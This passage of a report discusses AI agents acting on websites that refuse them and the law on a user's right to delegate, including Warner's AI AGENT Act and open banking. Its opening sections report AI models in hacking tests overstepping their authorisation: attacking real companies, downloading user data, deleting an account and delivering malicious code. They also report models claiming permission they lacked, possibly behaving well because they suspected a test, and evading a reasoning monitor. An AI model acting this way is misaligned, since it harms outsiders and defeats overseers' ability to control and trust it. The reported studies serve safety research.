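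In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find what it needed on its fictional target and came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four separate runs, and in one of them it downloaded user data and deleted an account. Anthropic later paused the transcript at different points and questioned the model. It said the company was real 89 per cent of the time, and it said it had authorisation to access the system 75 per cent of the time and was otherwise unsure. The model had inferred permission from the matching name and from being able to reach the site. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which attacked a different organisation, claimed authorisation every time.

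Anthropic then asked Opus 4.7 who had granted the authorisation and whether it extended to a real company's production system. The model conceded every time that it did not. The question hints strongly at the right answer, so these concessions don't prove that the model had known all along. When Anthropic re-ran key moments without any questions, the model's reasoning raised ownership or authorisation in only 1.5 per cent of cases. A permission check works better if it asks "Who authorised this, and where?" The answer must then include a name and a document that software or a person can check, whereas "Are you authorised?" invites a yes.

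Agents may also carry on because they have no way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its assigned target and tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. It tried to abort seven more times before the session ended. In another incident, an unreleased research model lost its target and went on to attack neighbouring systems. When Anthropic replayed that session with an instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task within four turns of losing the target every time. A deployer who wants an agent to stop at refusals should give it a command for stopping and accept stopping as a valid result.

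### Whether models heed a stated limit

Several experiments in 2026 tested what makes an agent refrain from acting. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-examined AISI's July incident. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers stopped Mythos 5's session just before it submitted the malicious code, edited the summary and let the model continue with simulated websites. Anthropic ran similar replays of its own incidents.

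| Model and study | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues | Up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider | Continued the attack in every sample |
| Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues | The same 16 edits and an explicit instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 samples |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | A reminder of the task's scope immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90 per cent of replays |
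| Mythos 5, Anthropic | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40 per cent |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Nothing | Acted on the real company's system in about 69 per cent |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted in about 67 per cent |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | A banner on the company's system refusing access | Acted in about 23 per cent, nearly always only to read |
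| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted |

Facts about the target had much less effect than statements about permission. After about four edits to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change with its answers. Five of the six other models that Järviniemi and colleagues report on showed the same gap to a lesser extent. A deployer therefore can't assume that an agent will refrain from an action it describes as harmful.

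In one set of Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route when the output immediately before its next action included a blunt statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet. In 22 per cent of those replays, it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The scope reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns. An agent can take more turns than that to fill in a long form, so a line about permission at the top of the florist's request may have little influence by the time the agent reaches the submit button. The permission check should run immediately before each state-changing action, preferably in code that the model can't skip.

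The banner was the closest thing in these tests to a refusal from the owner. It cut Opus 4.7's attempts to change something or get past the login from about 21 per cent to 2 per cent. The model still read public pages or user data in about 21 per cent of replays, so the banner did more to prevent damage than to protect privacy.

To see whether the July behaviour was exceptional, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. When Mythos 5 held back, it usually cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra more often reasoned that the attack was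 harmful or outside the task. A model that stops only because of practical obstacles may get past them as it becomes more capable.

Newer Claude models had low figures, but they suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra might act differently on a real website than its high figure suggests, because it stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. Even so, the attacks it attempted were outside its instructions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found before the model's release that it attempted such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

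All these experiments involved hacking exercises with the usual safeguards off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. An agent buying a power supply, for example, isn't told to break into anything. But the false police tip came from an ordinary web task.

Monitoring can catch some of what instructions miss, depending on what the monitor checks. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reviewed models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's attack because it accepted the model's statements that the environment was simulated. Monitors that check actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

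### Developers' rules on outsiders

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should treat people who are not giving them instructions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, asks it to be honest and considerate towards such people without representing their interests, and not to harm or deceive them on behalf of those instructing it. Claude should also stay within what those instructing it have authorised. If it can't finish a task within those limits, Anthropic would rather it report this than find a way around them. The constitution also asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real. Mythos 5 went against nearly all of this guidance in AISI's test six months later.

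OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. A model should treat instructions in a web page or a tool's output as information, with no authority of their own by default. Under the Spec, a model acting on its own should also keep to an agreed scope and limit side effects.

Anthropic likewise tells Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information. These rules protect against prompt injection, but a shop's notice that it doesn't accept agents reaches the model in the same way as text planted by an attacker. The model can take the notice into account, and the rules against harming outsiders may lead it to comply, but the shop has no authority to instruct it.

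This may partly explain why the operator's note stopped Opus 4.7 completely and the company's banner did not, although the note was also more forceful. The deployer can give owners some of its authority by instructing the agent in advance to treat any owner's refusal as if it came from the deployer. As with permission files, obeying a false refusal does the user little harm. The developer of the florist's agent could include the instruction for every user, so that she would not have to know to add it.

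## Whether a user's permission should override an owner's refusal

An agent that stops at every refusal can do only what owners allow. If Amazon turns away outside agents, users have to shop there by hand, however much they trust their agents. The Ninth Circuit ruled on one agent design and left contract claims open, so *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes too far when it describes retailers as facing agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. No general US statute gives users a right to send agents, so people on both sides are now arguing about what the rule should be.

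### The case for the user

Pattison and colleagues defend three principles:

- **Delegation.** Someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent she has authorised.
- **Transparency.** Agents should identify themselves and the people they act for, and platforms should disclose which agents they block and why.
- **Proportional restriction.** A platform should restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk, and by the least restrictive means.

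They argue that a delegate only exercises the authority of the person it represents. When a relative makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient, she exercises the patient's authority, and a hospital that ignored her would be ignoring the patient. By the same reasoning, a shop that turns away the florist's agent turns away the florist. Bandara and colleagues add that an agent should have the same access as its user and owe whatever the user would owe for it. The florist's agent could read any article she can read free, but would need her subscription for an article that requires one.

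Agents could also do for ordinary people what brokers and assistants now do mostly for the wealthy, such as comparing prices and disputing unfair charges. Some companies profit when customers forget to cancel a subscription or don't look for a cheaper product. These companies have the most to gain from refusing agents, at the expense of the customers who would benefit most from using them.

The third principle uses a three-part test borrowed from constitutional law. A restriction must help with the problem, no milder measure would work, and the restriction must not do more harm than good. Suppose a shop bans all agents because some of them fill baskets with stock they never buy. The ban would help, but limiting how long any basket can hold stock would also work, so the ban fails the second part. Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud, safety and other people's privacy as reasons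 to restrict agents. They reject locking in customers, protecting a market position and speculation about what might go wrong.

### The case for the owner

The florist's right to use the shop comes from the shop, which can attach conditions. A gym can sell a membership that only the member may use, and a university can require students to sit their own exams. If a shop offers accounts on the condition that customers do their own shopping, the florist was never entitled to send a delegate. The comparison with the patient doesn't help her, because she lacks the authority over the shop that a patient has over her own body.

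Pattison and colleagues reply that rules against human stand-ins exist to stop a second person from enjoying something without paying. An agent has no use for a power supply and would never have been a customer. But the agent's developer benefits. It may charge the florist a subscription, learn what she buys, and compete with the shop for advertising or sales.

Owners also bear risks that users don't see. When a thief buys something online with a stolen card, the shop often absorbs the loss. The shop also can't tell from outside whether a planted instruction has taken over an honest agent. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, asks how far forcing platforms to admit agents would give attackers more ways in. The firm cites the July 2026 attack in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

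Agents' speed makes the standard of "the same access as the user" hard to apply. An agent can check every second for a restocked item and buy it before anyone shopping by hand has seen it, which gives it a large advantage over other customers even though it has the same permission as its user. Congress acted on this concern for event tickets in 2016, when the Better Online Ticket Sales Act made it illegal to get around the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, even for a buyer who pays full price.

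Some online spaces exist for people to interact with each other. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia articles. Volunteers soon noticed, the agent said it was an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues agree with the ban and would let support groups and similar forums keep agents out, but they treat such cases as exceptions that need concrete justification. The organiser of a bereavement group might object that members would leave before she could show harm.

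California law gives some support to Amazon's comparison of Meta's Muse to a food-delivery app. Delivery companies used to list restaurants without asking, and customers blamed the restaurants for old menus and cold food. California responded with a law, in force since 2021, that bars delivery platforms from arranging orders from a restaurant without its agreement. However, nobody needs the restaurant's agreement to ask a friend to pick up dinner. Muse resembles the delivery company because Meta runs it as a business for many people, but it also resembles the friend because each order comes from one customer who chose to send it.

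Amazon has not always followed the restaurant rule itself. In January 2026, independent retailers complained that its "Buy for Me" feature was listing their products and placing orders on their websites without their agreement. Amazon let them opt out, which is weaker protection than it demands from Meta because retailers have to discover a listing before they can object.

### Whether an agent is like a browser or a representative

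Pattison and colleagues use two comparisons that are in tension. When they argue for access, they liken an agent to a browser and say that websites shouldn't treat visitors differently based on which one they use. When they discuss an agent's duties, they turn to the law on human representatives, who owe loyalty and care to the person they act for and must stay within their authority.

If the agent is only a browser, the owner has little reason to ask about it, but the florist is responsible for whatever it does. If it is a representative, she can expect loyalty from it, and the owner can reasonably ask whom it represents and what it may do. Pattison and colleagues want agents to provide that information, but where the user could have visited anonymously, they would let the agent show that it is authorised without naming her. Browsers aren't asked for this information, so the transparency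 principle already treats agents as more than browsers. The Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's Assistant as a tool when deciding who had accessed Amazon's computers. It wasn't deciding whether Amazon had to let anyone in, so that description doesn't settle the matter.

How much the agent decides seems a better guide than either label. If the florist has seen the basket and approved the price, the agent has done little more than fill in a form, and the shop has only weak reasons to refuse the order. If the agent chose the shop, the product and when to buy while she slept, the shop is dealing with a decision-maker it knows nothing about. A rule could therefore protect confirmed orders more strongly than unattended ones.

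An older precedent doesn't rely on this comparison. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) traces the idea of compulsory access back to the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to the telephone network. In 1968 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that telephone companies had to let customers attach such devices, though the companies could still exclude equipment that harmed the network. It was enough that customers found the Carterfone useful, that it did no harm, and that they had no other network to connect it to.

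### Whether lost advertising justifies a refusal

Pattison and colleagues doubt that it does. They argue that people may lawfully use ad blockers and that an agent ignoring advertisements has the same effect.

The comparison with ad blockers doesn't establish that a user's permission should override an owner's refusal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that offering an ad blocker was not unfair competition, partly because publishers could defend themselves by shutting out readers who used one. Many news sites do this. The law on ad blockers lets a reader try to avoid advertisements, but it doesn't oblige the publisher to serve her the page.

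A newspaper and a shop also lose different things. A free news page earns money from its readers' attention. Bandara and colleagues want an agent to owe what its user would owe, but an agent has no attention to give, so the publisher gets nothing unless something replaces it. They propose subscriptions that measure reading in tokens of text. If a page earns two cents from a person's visit, a two-cent charge would leave the publisher no worse off. Pattison and colleagues think agents make such small payments practical, because an agent can judge whether a page is worth two cents and spare its user the effort. But the market for these payments is still tiny, and a publisher whose income is falling now can't rely on money that may come later, so she has a fair reason to refuse agents until developers pay.

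The shop still gets paid for the power supply, but it loses income from sponsored results, which sellers buy in the hope of steering customers to their products. Where a sponsored result would have led the florist to a worse or more expensive part, she is better off without it, so the lost income is a poor reason for refusing an order she wants to place. The shop could instead charge the agent's developer a commission or raise the fees it charges sellers.

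### Whether one rule fits small sites and dominant platforms

The florist can buy elsewhere if a small shop refuses her agent, but if Amazon refuses it, she may lose access to a large part of the market, along with her order history and saved addresses. A duty to admit agents would also be harder for a small owner to meet than for Amazon. Amazon has engineers who can build an interface and investigate fraud, while the importer with the fault form may have one person who looks after the website one day a week.

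These differences favour a duty that applies only to large platforms, but the number of customers is an imperfect measure of how much a refusal matters. A video service with sixty million subscribers may have five close competitors they could switch to. A patient who wants an agent to book her appointments can't take her records and book elsewhere if the only hospital in town refuses, even though that hospital may have just forty thousand patients.

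Counting each site separately also leaves out the companies that block agents on behalf of many sites. Bandara and colleagues report that Cloudflare routes more than 16 per cent of internet traffic. Its default settings can determine whether thousands of small shops block agents, but a law about large consumer platforms might not cover it because its customers are mainly websites, not consumers. Requiring networks to get small owners' consent before blocking agents on their behalf would address this, and would take each owner a few minutes.

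### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Suppose the florist asks for two power supplies and her agent orders twenty. Courts would probably treat the order as hers, but the shop may still pay for part of the mistake. In the EU, a consumer can cancel most online purchases within 14 days. The shop has to refund the price and the standard delivery charge, and the eighteen extra power supplies may come back opened.

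A shop that chooses to accept agents takes on this risk in return for the sales. If the law makes it accept them, someone else should bear more of the cost. The developer is often the best candidate, since it can test the agent, add a confirmation step and spread occasional losses over all its customers. But it can't prevent every misunderstanding. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The agent followed her instruction, which included no price limit.

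It would be reasonable for the user to pay for purchases that fit what she approved, and for the developer to pay where the agent departed from it. That requires a record of what she approved, such as the signed spending limits that payment companies are introducing. Liability is harder to assign when someone manipulates the agent. If hidden text on a seller's product page makes the agent order twenty, the seller should pay, but may be impossible to find. The shop and the developer can then plausibly blame each other, since the shop hosted the page and the developer built an agent that followed the hidden text.

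### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would give users a right to send agents to the largest platforms. Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. Under the June draft, a platform qualifies if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The right applies to consumer services such as shops, social networks, personal finance and AI services. Of the florist's four owners, only the online shop could plausibly be big enough.

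The draft calls an authorised agent a "custodial user agent". A user could appoint one to shop, post, or change her account settings "on the same terms as a user", though never with greater access than she has. Platforms would have to maintain and document interfaces for these agents and give notice of changes. A platform with its own agent would have to offer competing agents an equivalent connection.

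Developers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, before their agents could use the interfaces. The FTC could let them register by declaring that they meet its terms. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration. Someone who runs an agent only for herself counts as a provider, so hobbyists would also have to register.

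Under the draft, a registered agent would owe its user duties that no contract could waive. It would have to take reasonable care, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, keep a record of its actions for her, and not benefit itself at her expense. It couldn't use her data for advertising, or pass her authority to another company's agent without her specific permission. All these duties protect the user. In a dispute about an order, for example, the florist would have a right to see the agent's record and could tell the agent to delete it, but the shop would have no right to see it.

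The draft limits the reasons for which a platform can turn an agent away:

| Platform's reason | What the June draft allows |
|---|---|
| The developer hasn't registered | Refusal |
| The agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity | Refusal |
| The user has withdrawn her consent | Refusal |
| The agent fails the platform's published privacy or security standards | Refusal, with a report to the FTC, an explanation to the developer, a provisional 14 days to fix the problem and a right of appeal |
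| The agent makes too many requests | A usage limit or a fee, in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access |
| The agent skips advertisements | No ground for refusal |
| The agent competes with the platform's own | No ground for refusal |

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) illustrates the rule on fees with an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. A platform might try to include lost advertising in the "cost" of providing access. The draft doesn't exclude that reading, but it lets developers ask the FTC to review a fee.

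The July bill kept the draft's main structure. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same four parts in its analysis of the bill: the right to delegate, the interfaces, the agents' duties and registration. The main change was in the circumstances of the bill's introduction. Warner introduced it as one of several AI bills, including one that would require security testing of advanced models before release. He cited the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had linked to its own agents that same day.

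The bill may do less for agents like Comet than its aims suggest. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that it doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. The bill envisages a separate access route for agents, where the platform can check their registration and block bad ones. Developers would have to redesign browser-controlling agents to use that route, and the dispute over agents' use of the ordinary one would continue.

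The bill also does not settle who pays for agents' mistakes. The June draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to protect businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse and errors. Platforms might therefore have to admit agents before anyone has decided who will cover the losses.

Goodman doubts that anyone can yet check whether agents fulfil their duties. An agent's explanation of its own reasoning is unreliable, and an honest mistake about what the user wanted may look the same as favouring a paying seller. She also questions the choice of the FTC as regulator. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss commissioners of independent agencies. An FTC that answers to the president would decide which companies' agents could enter the country's largest websites.

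The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor at introduction and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

### Open banking as a working precedent

European banks had much the same argument with payment companies before AI agents. Companies such as Sofort, in Germany, asked customers for their online-banking details, logged in as them and paid shops from their accounts. German banks' terms restricted customers from sharing PINs and one-time codes with such services. In 2016 Germany's competition authority found those terms unlawful because they shut out the banks' competitors.

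By then the EU had adopted its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which turned this informal access into a right. Since 2018, a bank that offers online accounts has had to let a customer use an outside company to see her account or make payments from it. The bank can't require the company to sign a contract first. It may refuse the company access only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator and normally tell the customer.

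In return, the outside company has to meet conditions that most AI agents don't:

- It needs approval from a financial regulator. A company that starts payments needs at least €50,000 in initial capital, and all need insurance or a similar guarantee.
- It identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate, so it can't pose as the customer.
- It needs the customer's explicit consent and may use her data only for the service she asked for.
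- If she isn't actively using the service, it can normally fetch her account information no more than four times a day.

If somebody takes money without the customer's authorisation, the directive normally requires her bank to refund her by the end of the next business day, even if the payment went through an outside company. She doesn't have to find out which of the two was at fault. The bank can then recover the money from the company if the company was responsible, and the company has to prove that its own part of the process worked properly.

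This system reflects all three of Pattison and colleagues' principles. The customer can delegate, the provider identifies itself, and the bank needs a specific reason to refuse. PSD2 adds a licence and a rule about losses, which answer two of the owners' best objections. A bank doesn't have to judge an unknown company's honesty on its own, and the company has insurance if something goes wrong.

Britain kept the EU's open-banking rules after leaving and also ordered its nine largest banks to build a common interface. By July 2025, it had more than 15 million open-banking users. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina et al., 2025) studied open-banking policies in 49 countries and found that new financial companies entered the market after governments adopted them. In British data, customers used open banking to get financial advice and credit. But the paper's model also predicted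 higher prices for some borrowers, including people who prefer not to share their data, because lenders may draw conclusions from the refusal. The same could happen with agents if shops came to suspect customers who arrived without one, or with an unfamiliar one.

A study for the European Commission estimated the one-off cost of the interfaces to banks at about €2.2 billion. Some banks also complied in ways that discouraged customers, for example by making them prove their identity several times or type in long account numbers. In 2020 the European Banking Authority published an opinion listing practices that counted as unlawful obstacles. In November 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed on new payment rules that deal with such obstacles more directly and require banks to give customers a dashboard for managing permissions. A right of access for shopping agents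 would need similar enforcement, since a platform can technically comply with such a law while providing a slow and awkward interface.

Agent access would be harder to standardise for shops than for banks. Open banking covers a few well-defined actions, mainly reading an account and making a payment, and the money belongs to the customer. An agent on a shop's site might search, compare, negotiate, return goods and write reviews, and most of what it uses belongs to the shop or its sellers. PSD2's refund rule also covers only payments the customer didn't authorise. If she let an agent choose what to buy and it chose badly, she may well have authorised the payment, so PSD2 doesn't clearly entitle her to a refund for the most common kind of agent mistake.

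### The American rule on bank data

The United States has had a similar right on paper since 2010. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires banks to give consumers their account data, and the act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement this. It would have required banks with more than $850 million in assets to share data free of charge with companies their customers had authorised. Those companies would have had to keep only the data they reasonably needed and renew their permission each year.

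Banks sued on the day the bureau finished the rule. After the change of administration, the bureau told the court in May 2025 that its own rule was unlawful, then decided in July to rewrite it. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while reconsidering it. JPMorgan Chase had meanwhile begun negotiating fees with the companies that collect customers' data, and by November 2025 it had agreements covering most of the requests it received.

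Two of the questions the bureau reopened also divide users and owners over AI agents. The first is who counts as a consumer's representative. Banks argue that a representative must have a duty of loyalty to the customer, as a trustee does, and that a company doesn't qualify just because she clicked to accept its terms. The duties in Warner's bill would help an AI agent meet that stricter definition. The second question is whether banks may charge for providing data. A small fee can recover their costs, but a large one has the same effect as a refusal.

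### Competition law

US competition law generally does not require a company to help its rivals. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), and Pattison and colleagues expect platforms to rely on it when they refuse agents. The exceptions are narrow, but courts have sometimes condemned a product change whose only real effect was to exclude competitors. The medical company C.R. Bard lost a case over a redesigned biopsy gun that no longer accepted other companies' needles. A shop might face a similar claim if it reorganised its pages solely to confuse outside agents while its own agent still worked.

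Pattison and colleagues see more promise in the FTC's power over deceptive practices. If a service sells subscriptions without mentioning that it slows down customers' agents, it may be hiding something that would affect their decision to buy. Under this theory, platforms would have to disclose their refusals but could still refuse.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission has designated, including Amazon's marketplace. A gatekeeper must give users, and companies they authorise, free and continuous access to data the users have provided or generated on the platform. The florist could use this right to let an agent read her Amazon order history, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to accept an order from the agent.

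The DMA applies to agents more directly on phones. Gatekeepers must let other companies' services work with the same operating system features that their own services use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for Google, including how rival AI services should be able to use the Android features available to Gemini. Enforcement may be slow, though. Goodman notes that the Commission has already struggled to enforce the act's interoperability rules against Apple and Meta.

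General EU competition law may cover some of the remaining cases. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an app for finding car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for dashboard screens. The court held that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outside developers may break the law by excluding one of them, even if the developer could survive without the platform. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp while Meta's own remained.

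Both cases concerned platforms that already had a way for outside companies to gain access. A shop that has dealt only with customers could argue that it has excluded nobody, because it never opened its store to other companies' software. If courts accept that argument, the safest legal course for a dominant shop would be to admit no outside agents, because experimenting with a few would oblige it to justify each refusal.
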